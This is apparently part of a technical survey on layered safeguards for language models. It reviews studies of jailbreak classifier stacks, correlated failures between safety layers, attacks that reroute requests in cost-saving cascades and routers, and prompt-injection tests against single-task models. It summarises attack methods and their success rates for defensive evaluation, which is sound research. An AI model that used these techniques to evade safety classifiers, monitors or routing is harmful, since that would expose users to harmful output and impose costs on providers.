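The attack took months to develop, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with less time. UK AISI also ran the attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Both companies have since added specific protections.

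UK AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each exchange separately. A cascade of classifiers makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed. Monitoring whole accounts and banning attackers can limit both the number of attempts and how much help an attacker gets after the first success.

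## A seven-layer stack of safeguards, measured layer by layer

Anthropic paid people to attack its cascade as a whole, so the test could not measure how much each part contributed. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then in combination. All seven are meant to make jailbreaks less likely to succeed, and none limits what an attacker gains from one that does.

The safeguards protected two models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about seven billion parameters. The researchers made Vicuna their main subject because it is fairly easy to jailbreak, and they could only find out whether safeguards fail together if the safeguards sometimes failed.

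The researchers used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated attacker that was told which safeguard it faced searched for wording that would get each request answered. They ran the search three times, making 300 attempts per safeguard, and a separate language model judged whether the answers were harmful. They also measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests that the benchmark pairs with the harmful ones.

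| Safeguard on Vicuna | How it works | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing text that Vicuna rates as very improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Linear probe on activations near the start of Vicuna | 75% | 15% |
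| Middle probe | Linear probe on activations about halfway through Vicuna | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | Adds a fixed instruction that makes Vicuna more likely to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Scrambled copies | Runs four copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters changed, and goes with the majority on whether to refuse | 65% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | A separate model judges the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |

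Only the guard classifier made a large difference. The scrambled copies helped somewhat, and the results for the other five layers were within the margin of error of the result with no safeguard. The guard had eight billion parameters, slightly more than the model it protected, so its success is weak evidence about what several small models can do.

### Three questions about failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

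- Do the same harmful requests get past each layer when the attacker can tailor the wording to that layer?
- Do different layers fail on the same prompt, word for word?
- How often does an attacker get past the assembled stack?

A request might get past a filter in one wording and a guard in another, even if no single wording gets past both. The two-layer formula given earlier applies only when both layers receive the same prompt.

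The researchers listed the requests that got past each layer and calculated the correlation ρ between every two lists. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, ρ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, those figures suggest that the layers share many weak points.

A control experiment pointed to a simpler explanation. The researchers ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two safeguards that did nothing would seem to fail together. Hard inputs had a similar effect on the separately written programs in the 1986 experiment.

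Five of the 15 pairs had correlations above 0.62, by at most 0.026. The control's three estimates varied by more than that, from 0.56 to 0.66, so the researchers could not distinguish any pair from two runs with no safeguard. When they adjusted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

This means the test cannot attribute the layers' shared failures to the way the safeguards work. It does not mean that the layers fail independently, which would require a correlation near zero. Errors by the automatic judge do not seem to explain the result. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly those where the judge had given inconsistent verdicts or none. With those labels, the control correlation was 0.594, and no pair exceeded it.

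The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These low figures are weak evidence of variety, because the guard let through only about three requests per run, too few to compare with those that another safeguard let through. The method therefore works worst on the most effective safeguards.

### The same prompts for every layer

To test whether the layers fail on the same prompts, the researchers collected 800 prompts from one run of the attacks and gave all of them to every layer. The guard blocked 786, the middle probe 30, the anomaly check 7, and the likelihood filter and early probe none.

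The failures of the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both layers passed every prompt to Vicuna, which gave the same answers each time. Two active safeguards that failed on exactly the same prompts would have the same correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such comparisons, so that inactive safeguards are easy to recognise.

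Most of these layers can work under other conditions. The researchers set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and the attack produced natural-sounding prompts that scored below the blocking thresholds. At the same setting, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds a string of nonsense to the request. The middle probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording.

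A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those 514 would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

The researchers then attacked the layers in combination. They compared the results with a prediction based on the earlier tests of each layer alone. The prediction was the number of requests that had got past every layer in the combination in those tests.

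| Layers protecting Vicuna | Successful attacks | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and scrambled copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

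All seven layers together let through seven of 300 attacks (2.3%), compared with nine (3%) for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the guard, the other six layers together let through 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of those six alone, so stacking gave a real but small improvement. None of the four pairs of layers did better than the stronger layer in it.

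Multiplying the six layers' individual rates, as if they failed independently, would have predicted an attack success rate of about 14% instead of the measured 57%. Much of the error arises because about a quarter of the attacks fail against Vicuna with no safeguard, and multiplying counts those failures once for every layer. By this method, even six layers that did nothing would appear to reduce attack success to 0.74⁶, or 16%.

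The prediction from separate tests avoids this mistake but was still too optimistic, by ten percentage points for the six-layer stack and seven to nine for the pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. Chance in the separate searches could explain much of it, since a request that fails against one layer through bad luck counts as blocked. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both succeed on

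0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The same method would therefore predict that two layers that do nothing lower attack success from 74% to 67%, a drop close to the gap found for the pairs. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds up the results of separate tests will expect more protection than the full stack provides.

### Harmless requests refused

The full stack refused 83% of the matched harmless requests. The predicted rate was 60%, the share of requests that at least one layer had refused on its own. The stack refused all of those requests and another 23 that no layer had refused alone.

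Interactions between layers are a better explanation here, because all three runs gave identical results. Two layers change Vicuna's input, one by adding an instruction to refuse and the other by scrambling the prompt. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. They also change the activations the probes read.

On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398, or 99.5%, compared with 16% for unprotected Vicuna. The requests in both sets resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. Adding the other six layers to the guard stopped at most two more attacks in 300, but raised false refusals on the matched set from 26% to 83%. Without the guard, those six layers still refused 82% of the matched set.

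A fair test of stacking holds false alarms constant. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) did this by setting each of seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. Four of the monitors were guard classifiers, and three were based on the protected model's activations. The test used 344 harmful requests that a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

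The best single guard missed 153 of these requests. The best pair of monitors, which flagged a prompt if either one did, missed 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. The best guard alone missed 116 when its threshold was relaxed to allow the same rate. No such pair beat the best guard when the pair's false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs. All seven monitors together missed 184, because each had to flag fewer prompts to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

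Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. Karne attributes the overlap to a shared tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Retraining helped far more than stacking. After one guard was trained on harmful and harmless requests at several levels of bluntness, it caught 89% of the softly worded requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. None of these requests were in its training data.

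### A second kind of attack

The guard was much less effective against a second automated attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, which tested about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first. This attack succeeded 22% of the time against unprotected Vicuna and 19% of the time against the guard, compared with 3% for the first attack against the guard. Against unprotected Vicuna and every other layer, the second attack succeeded less often than the first.

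The refusal instruction did the opposite, making no difference to the first attack but reducing the second attack's success to 7%. This is the study's best evidence for using different layers, since each of these two stopped an attack that the other mostly missed. However, the researchers ran the second attack only against single layers, so nobody knows how well the pair or the full stack would resist it. The refusal instruction also caused the most false refusals.

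The accuracy of other guards varies just as widely between tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Another guard's accuracy fell by just 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts.

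The results for Llama 2 were less informative because the first attack succeeded on only 15% of requests with no safeguard. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets. Unprotected Llama 2 already refused half of the matched set. Without the guard, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attempts, slightly more than the best single layer (5.3%) and well above the 1.3% predicted from separate tests.

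This is a single study of two small, old models, and it covers only single-message jailbreaks. Newer models, better-tuned thresholds or a different order of layers could give different results. The false refusals in particular reflect this choice of layers, since a developer who measured false refusals would probably leave out the refusal instruction.

### Published defences against determined attackers

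Stronger attacks have also defeated many individual safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attackers with ample computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants beat every defence they faced.

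Four of the 12 were guard classifiers for detecting prompt injection. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, including one from Protect AI, the company that recommends suites of small classifiers, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Those figures are for single guards, but Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked against several guards combined, and that stacking more detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem". They still consider detectors useful for stopping less skilled attackers. Because they did not limit the attacker's computing power, their results show that the defences can be beaten, but are weaker evidence of how much work each one adds for an attacker.

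Other researchers have attacked complete pipelines of safeguards and defeated them too.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) measured the effect of extra attempts on two models with seven or eight billion parameters, each with two added layers. The first layer marks the user's message as data and reminds the model of its safety rules. In the second, the model rereads its answer in a separate step and withholds it if it judges the answer harmful.

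| Share of 300 harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, one fixed prompt | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Both layers, one fixed prompt | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| No defence, up to ten adaptive attempts | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Both layers, up to ten adaptive attempts | 45.0% | 11.7% |

The layers helped in every case, but far less on Qwen when the attacker could retry. Retrying helped the attacker more than seeing Qwen's replies did. In a smaller test on 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies still beat the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one who did.

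On Qwen, the first layer reduced the success rate of fixed prompts from 34.0% to 18.3%, and the check on answers reduced it further to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues also found that two defences that only modify the prompt shared many weaknesses, since 73% of the requests that got past one also got past the other. Checking the answer can catch harmful output that both miss, but this depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing.

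On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The answer check caused 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. The rest came from the first layer or were refusals the model would have made anyway.

### Tests in which stacking helped more

Stacks of safeguards work best against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared combinations drawn from 15 defences, using attacks selected for success against unprotected models. The strongest combination placed two guards before the model and three after it, and also modified the prompt. It cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but raised false refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording from zero to about 8%. Using just two guards before the model cut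 attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% respectively, with 1.2% false refusals. Luo and Han acknowledge that their selection may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

A public contest provides better evidence, because the attackers knew how the defences worked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants sent prompt injections to a simulated email assistant. In the most complex scenario, the attacker had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, 31.8% of the teams that tried got past the best single defence, a language model that judged incoming emails. Only 16.6% got past a combination of four defences. In a second round with improved defences, nobody got past the full combination on that model.

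One reason may be that the attacker's two aims, controlling the assistant and avoiding detection, conflicted. In the first round, about 19% of the emails that the defences detected would have made the assistant send a message, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Instructions clear enough to control the assistant were apparently easier to detect. A layered defence can benefit from this conflict even if an attacker can achieve each aim separately.

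When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the defences on every first-round email that had triggered a message, the judge alone caught 99.4% and a combination of detectors caught 99.8%. The extra detectors therefore removed about two-thirds of the judge's misses. These were recorded attacks, so none was a new attempt to beat that combination.

Variety may help most when two checks work in fundamentally different ways. Yang found that two AI judges often missed the same dangerous actions by AI agents, but also tested a judge alongside 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and the judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

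Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their individual miss rates. If the layers fail independently, n = 2. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, but for the pair of judges described earlier it is only 1.3. Across all the pairs tested, when an action counted as missed unless a check blocked it outright, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

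Making one layer more accurate did not always improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% by the same strict count, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

None of Yang's test cases came from an adaptive attacker, and anyone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases from areas they did not cover, mainly cloud services and software infrastructure.

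## Cost-saving cascades and routers under attack

Cascades and routers built to save money closely resemble the security designs above, but they can be easier to attack than the large model alone.

### How the designs save money

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) proposed the design that most later cascades of language models follow. In March 2023, input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million, 150 times as much as for a small model called GPT-J, so using GPT-J wherever it was good enough could save a lot of money.

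In one test, Chen and colleagues' system predicted the direction of the gold price from financial headlines. GPT-J answered first, and a much smaller language model, trained to predict whether an answer is correct, scored its answer between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system returned the answer. Otherwise a second inexpensive model tried, and its answer needed a score above 0.37. If that answer also fell short, the system used GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were right about some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. Across all their tests, Chen and colleagues matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

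A router estimates from the request alone, without a trial answer, how likely the large model is to do better than the small one. If the estimate is above a threshold, the router sends the request to the large model. The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of normal traffic, such as half, goes to the large model.

Microsoft offers a router of this kind in its Azure AI Foundry service. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) says the router uses a language model to choose between GPT-5 and smaller, faster models, with reported savings of up to 60%.

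In Anthropic's screening cascade, the cheap first stage only decides whether a second classifier should check an exchange, and the same large model writes every answer, whereas in a cost-saving cascade the cheap model's answer can reach the user. An attacker who wants forbidden or wrong answers from a cost-saving cascade therefore gains by keeping a request at the weakest model. Someone who wants better answers than they paid for, or who wants to run up the provider's bill, gains by forcing needless escalation to a stronger model.

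### How much the small model adds to the risk

For a cascade of two models, the difference between its error rate and the large model's is

extra errors = s × (e_small − e_large)

Here s is the share of requests that the small model ends up answering, and both error rates are for those requests only. Suppose the small model answers 60% of requests and gets 5% of them wrong, while the large model would have got 3% of those same requests wrong. The cascade then makes 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, more errors per 100 requests than the large model alone. Now suppose an attack raises the small model's share to 90%, its error rate to 50% and the large model's error rate to 10%. The difference becomes 0.9 × 40, or 36 errors per 100 requests.

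Sun and colleagues derive a version of this formula for any number of stages. They conclude that a cascade is less accurate than its largest model if the largest model does at least as well on the requests that the smaller ones keep, and better on some of them. They call this a mild condition, but it can fail without an attack. FrugalGPT was more accurate than GPT-4, and one of Sun and colleagues' own cascades scored 78% when its large model alone scored 76%. This can happen because a good checker keeps the answers that the small model gets right, including a few that the large model would get wrong. The argument is stronger under attack, because the attacker can fool the checker too.

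### An attack on the small model and its checker

Sun and colleagues tested this on 33 cascades, using 12 types of language model and nine datasets. Their attack adds a short string to each request. Part of the string pushes the small model towards a wrong answer, and the rest pushes the checker to accept or reject that answer. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the small models, the checkers and the rules connecting them, as would be possible with an open-source system.

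They report that the attack reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token cost by up to 148.9% and raised jailbreak success by up to 81.4%. These are the largest relative changes, and they come from different tests. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 12.5%. The jailbreak figure is the relative fall in the share of harmful requests that the cascade blocked, from 97% to 18%, so the share that succeeded rose from 3% to 82%.

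The rise in token cost was measured in a two-stage cascade that answered questions about short passages. Token cost here weights each token by the size of the model that processes it.

| System | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade, no attack | 84.0% | 102 |
| Cascade, random text added | 68.5% | 215 |
| Cascade, attack aimed at accuracy | 16.0% | 61 |
| Cascade, attack aimed at cost | 66.0% | 255 |
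| Large model alone, no attack | 86.5% | 277 |

An attacker cannot do the greatest damage to accuracy and cost at once. To lower accuracy the most, the attack has to make the cascade accept wrong answers from the small model, which makes the cascade cheaper to run because fewer queries reach the large model. Random text alone raised the cost about three-quarters as much as the most expensive attack did, so much of the problem is that unfamiliar text confuses the small model or its checker. Even at its most expensive, the cascade cost less than using the large model for everything.

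The typical effect was also severe. Across the ten two-stage tests with full access, the attack aimed at accuracy reduced performance by 44% to 81%, with a median of 71%. The attack aimed at cost raised token cost by 26% to 149%, with a median of 53%.

Sun and colleagues also used strings designed against open models, unchanged, on cascades of commercial models. Accuracy fell by 17% to 25%, and cost fell by 10% to 45%. For example, with Grok-3-mini as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 74.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran alone, the same strings reduced its accuracy only from 94% to 88%.

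This is good evidence that a cascade can inherit the weaknesses of its small model. It is less clear how much worse the cascade is than its large model against a determined attacker, because nobody designed these strings to fool the large model. The checkers in the commercial cascades were also small open models of the same few types used in the other tests, which probably helped the attack transfer.

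### Forcing a request up to the large model

A router has no trial answer to corrupt, so an attacker only needs to change its estimate. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four openly available routers by putting a short piece of meaningless text in front of every request. Telling the router to treat the request as complex did not work, but text found by automated search did. When they had full knowledge of the router, the search took between six and 31 minutes on average. The same text then moved between 73% and 100% of the requests meant for the small model to the large one, depending on the router and the type of question. They also succeeded against routers they could not inspect, including commercial ones.

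They describe two reasons to do this. One is to inflate a company's costs, and the other is a form of arbitrage. If an application charges X per request because it expects to use the small model for most requests, and the large model costs Y, a user who always gets the large model gains Y − X each time. The answers improved where the large model was clearly better. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

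*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on cascades that answer questions about pictures. These cascades escalate to the large model when the small model has low confidence in its answer. The attack surrounds the picture with a patterned border that lowers this confidence but leaves the picture readable. To design the border, the attacker needs the output probabilities of the small model or a related one, but does not need to know how the cascade measures confidence. Even in cascades that normally escalate few requests, nearly all requests with the border went to the large model. In a cascade that normally escalated 10% of requests, the attack raised the share of correct answers the user received from 74% to 90%. Compressing the images or adding noise weakened the attack but did not stop it.

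At most, forced escalation makes the provider pay for both models on every request. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per request and the large one 50. A cascade that escalates 10% of requests costs 1 + 0.10 × 50, or 6 units per request on average. If an attacker forces every request to escalate, the cost rises to 51 units, which is more than eight times what the provider planned for but only 2% more than running the large model every time. Forced escalation could still overload a service that has too little capacity for its large model. It does not make harmful answers more likely, as long as the large model is the harder one to jailbreak.

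### Forcing a request down to the small model

Sending requests the other way, to the small model, is worse for safety. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four types of router with GPT-4o as the large model and Mixtral-8x7B as the small one. The tests used 50 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these 250 prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%.

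| Type of router | Harmful answers without rerouting | Harmful answers after the most effective rerouting attack | Share of prompts the attack left with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 61.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 96.2% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% |

(Matrix factorisation is a method that learns a numerical profile for each model and compares it with the request.)

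The large rise for one router has attracted the most attention in the paper's own discussion, but the column for no rerouting matters at least as much. If a share w of harmful prompts goes to the small model, the expected rate of harmful answers is

w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%

With w at one half, the formula gives 43.2%, close to what all four routers produced. Adding a router therefore made harmful answers about four times as common as with GPT-4o alone, before anyone attacked the router. With w at 96.2%, the formula gives 73.5%, almost exactly the worst result in the table. The researchers set each router's threshold so that half of these prompts went to each model, and a router in a real product might send more or fewer of them to the small model.

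Rerouting requests to the small model was also harder than rerouting them to the large one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text tends to make a request look more complex, which leads the router to send it to the large model. But they cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI that a short phrase in front of a harmful request was enough to make GPT-5's router choose a cheaper and less secure model.

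### Detecting rerouting

Using several routers did not help. When Zhang and colleagues had all four vote on where to send each request, attempts to reach the large model succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that made one router choose the large model usually worked on the others too.

The paper's defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that runs before the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones, judges whether each pair is of the same kind, and blocks the request if most comparisons suggest an attack. This takes about 9 milliseconds. It reduced the success rate of attempts to reach the large model from 86–100% to zero. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average, and about 4% of difficult ones.

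This test was easy because RerouteGuard had trained on examples of the same three attack methods. An adaptive attacker who could see only the router's and guard's scores still failed every time, but one with full access to both systems succeeded on 26% to 32% of requests. The researchers tested RerouteGuard only against attacks that force requests up to the large model, so its effect on the more dangerous kind of attack is unknown.

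General-purpose filters did worse in Sun and colleagues' tests. Three filters that look for unnatural text raised accuracy under attack from 23% to between 42% and 50%, compared with 78% before the attack. At its strictest setting, the filter that stopped the most attacks (about 80%) also interfered with 46% of normal requests.

Providers can also look at patterns across requests. Shafran and colleagues suggest flagging users whose requests reach the large model unusually often. A provider could also look for users whose sensitive requests keep going to the small model.

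### When a pool is only as safe as its weakest member

A pool of models is only as safe as its weakest member if an attacker can choose to send requests to that member and its answers reach the user unchecked. The pool's attack success rate is then that member's rate, and a large model elsewhere in the pool gives no protection. If the attacker cannot influence the routing, the pool's rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how many harmful requests each receives.

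An attacker may not need a special method to get a request sent to the small model. If half of all wordings go to the small model, and each new wording is an independent chance, five attempts will reach it at least once 97% of the time. The attacker benefits only if that model is capable enough to give a useful answer. Zhang and colleagues measured whether answers were harmful, but not whether they would have been useful to a criminal.

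One remedy is to check the answers on every route with the same guard classifier. If the guard missed 10% of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them, Mixtral's 76% would fall to 7.6%, below GPT-4o's rate without a guard. But a wording that gets past the guard on one route will get past it on all of them. The guard also has to work on text, because a linear probe like Anthropic's fits only one model, and a pool of five models would need five probes.

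Another remedy is to exclude any model that falls below a minimum standard of robustness. Developers would have to attack each model directly, because testing the whole pool under normal routing gives only the average. If every model's attack success rate is below 15% in these direct tests, an attacker who chooses the route cannot raise the pool's rate above 15% for the same attacks. This may exclude the cheapest models, but the developer can keep the rest of the saving.

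A cascade's checker could also screen answers for harm. FrugalGPT's checker predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it could accept a correct answer to a forbidden question.

These checks can cost much less than a cascade saves. In the example above, a guard that costs 1 unit per request would raise the average cost from 6 units to 7, compared with 50 for the large model alone without a guard.

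## A single-task model that does not follow instructions

The small models in a cost-saving cascade follow instructions just as the large one does, but developers can also try to build a specialised model that performs one task and follows no instructions. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues proposed this as a defence against prompt injection in *Jatmo* (2023). *Jatmo* is the clearest test of whether specialisation alone makes an attack less likely, because the specialised model does the same job as the general model it replaces.

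### How Jatmo works

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a *base model* on a huge collection of text, which teaches it to continue whatever text it receives. If that text is a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model might continue with a request for a cake recipe. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on examples of requests and good responses, so that it responds with the recipe.

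Piet and colleagues trace prompt injection to two causes: the lack of separation between instructions and data, and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to obey instructions wherever they appear. Jatmo is meant to remove both causes. An ordinary application sends a general model M a fixed prompt P followed by the data D. Jatmo uses a model F that receives only the data:

ordinary application: output = M(P + D)

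Jatmo: output = F(D)

To build F, the developer collects typical inputs for the task, such as sets of product reviews. A general "teacher" model then receives each input with the prompt and writes the output. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the pairs of inputs and outputs, leaving out the prompt. The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, so the developer must give it only inputs that contain no injected instructions.

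Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model. With 400 examples per task, the trained models came within 2% of the teacher's quality. Summarizing news took only 100 examples, and summarizing product reviews took ten. A developer with a single real example can use GPT-4 to generate similar ones. Models trained on 800 generated examples reached 96% of the teacher's quality.

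### The original test

The researchers tested seven tasks. They took ten injections from a public hacking contest and wrote three more for each task, then placed each at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input. An attack succeeded if the model replied with only the word "HACKED". The table gives the success rate of the most effective injection at each position.

| Task | Jatmo's quality compared with GPT-3.5 | Success against GPT-3.5 (start, middle, end) | Highest success against Jatmo |
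|---|---|---|---|
| Describing computer code | 2% lower | 98%, 12%, 96% | 0% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 2% lower | 100%, 89%, 99% | 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | Same | 98%, 93%, 100% | 2% |
| Translating English into French | 1% lower | 100%, 52%, 100% | 0% |
| Summarising news | Same | 99%, 71%, 100% | 1% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89%, 84%, 85% | 0% |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 1% lower | 99%, not tested, 100% | 0% |

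On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5 and less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo.

The test was easier on Jatmo than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the ten contest injections because they worked best against GPT-3.5, so the attacks were not designed to beat Jatmo. The researchers also defined a successful attack strictly. They found two outputs in which the news model wrote "HACKED" and then completed the summary, and they counted neither as a success. GPT-3.5 scored the quality of the four writing tasks, so it was grading imitations of its own work.

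### The 2025 re-test

In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) applied Jatmo's method to three open models and attacked them with a modified version of HouYi, an automated tool. HouYi joins an ordinary input, a separator such as a line break, and a malicious instruction, then varies the parts to find combinations that work. Suri and McCrae replaced the tool's automatic rewording with variants they had prepared using ChatGPT.

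The models had to summarise three reviews of beauty products. One set of 72 attacks contained an instruction to add "pwned" to the end of the summary, and another 72 contained an instruction to reveal the current date. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is already instruction-tuned, on the same 1,500 examples.

| Model | Summary score | "Pwned" attacks that succeeded | Date attacks that succeeded | Average |
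|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The summary score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary.)

Attacks again succeeded far less often with Jatmo's method than with the baseline. But at least four of the 72 attacks of each type worked on each of the three models, so an attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed. Some successful attacks mixed languages. Others used words such as "python" or "script", which made the model write code instead of a summary.

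In the original study, Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on one task would not protect it, but they did not test this. Suri and McCrae tested it with GPT-3.5 and found no protection. However, they did not test instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA or Qwen, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves rather than the method.

The models that summarised better were also easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae interpret this as a trade-off between quality and security, but the evidence is weak. Of 144 attacks, 14 succeeded against the smallest model and 16 against LLaMA, which is practically the same, so among the Jatmo models the trend depends on the larger Qwen. The methods section does not describe how that model was trained. GPT-3.5 had an advantage in the quality score because it wrote the reference summaries. Size alone does not explain the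 pattern, since LLaMA was larger than the most vulnerable Jatmo model.

The re-test's success rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Adding a word to a normal summary counted as a success in the re-test but not in the original. The re-test also covered only one task and did not include davinci-002.

### Why base models can still obey

Jatmo is based on the assumption that a model without instruction tuning cannot follow instructions. A year before the re-test, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that such a model often can after fine-tuning on a single task. They fine-tuned base models on one narrow kind of text, such as poems or solutions to school mathematics problems, then gave them general requests. A model trained only to write poems from their titles gave a sensible prose answer when asked how US states got their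 names.

An AI judge compared these models' answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The LLaMA 2 base model won 2.4% of comparisons before this training, 22.9% after training on poems, and 23.7% after training on mathematics. Chess games were the only training data that made no difference, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves.

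Base models apparently learn to connect requests with suitable answers during their original training, and almost any fine-tuning can bring this ability out. Hewitt and colleagues brought it out without fine-tuning, by adding three simple rules that adjusted the probabilities of the model's next words. They advise developers to test a single-task model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

Their results also suggest why Jatmo works as well as it does. The model trained on mathematics kept to its trained style when a request resembled its training examples, and behaved more like a general assistant when it did not. A set of reviews with one planted sentence still mostly resembles the reviews a summariser was trained on. In the original Jatmo test, the injection that succeeded against the review summariser was much longer than the rest of the input, which would have made the input look less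 like the training data.

### What the design gives up

Jatmo requires a separate model for every prompt an application uses. An application with 20 prompts would need 20 models and, at 400 examples each, 8,000 teacher outputs. Changing a prompt means training its model again. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) considered Jatmo "not vulnerable to prompt injection" but criticised this inefficiency. The re-test later showed that Jatmo is vulnerable to some extent. Running the models can still take little compute, because a single task may need only a small model.

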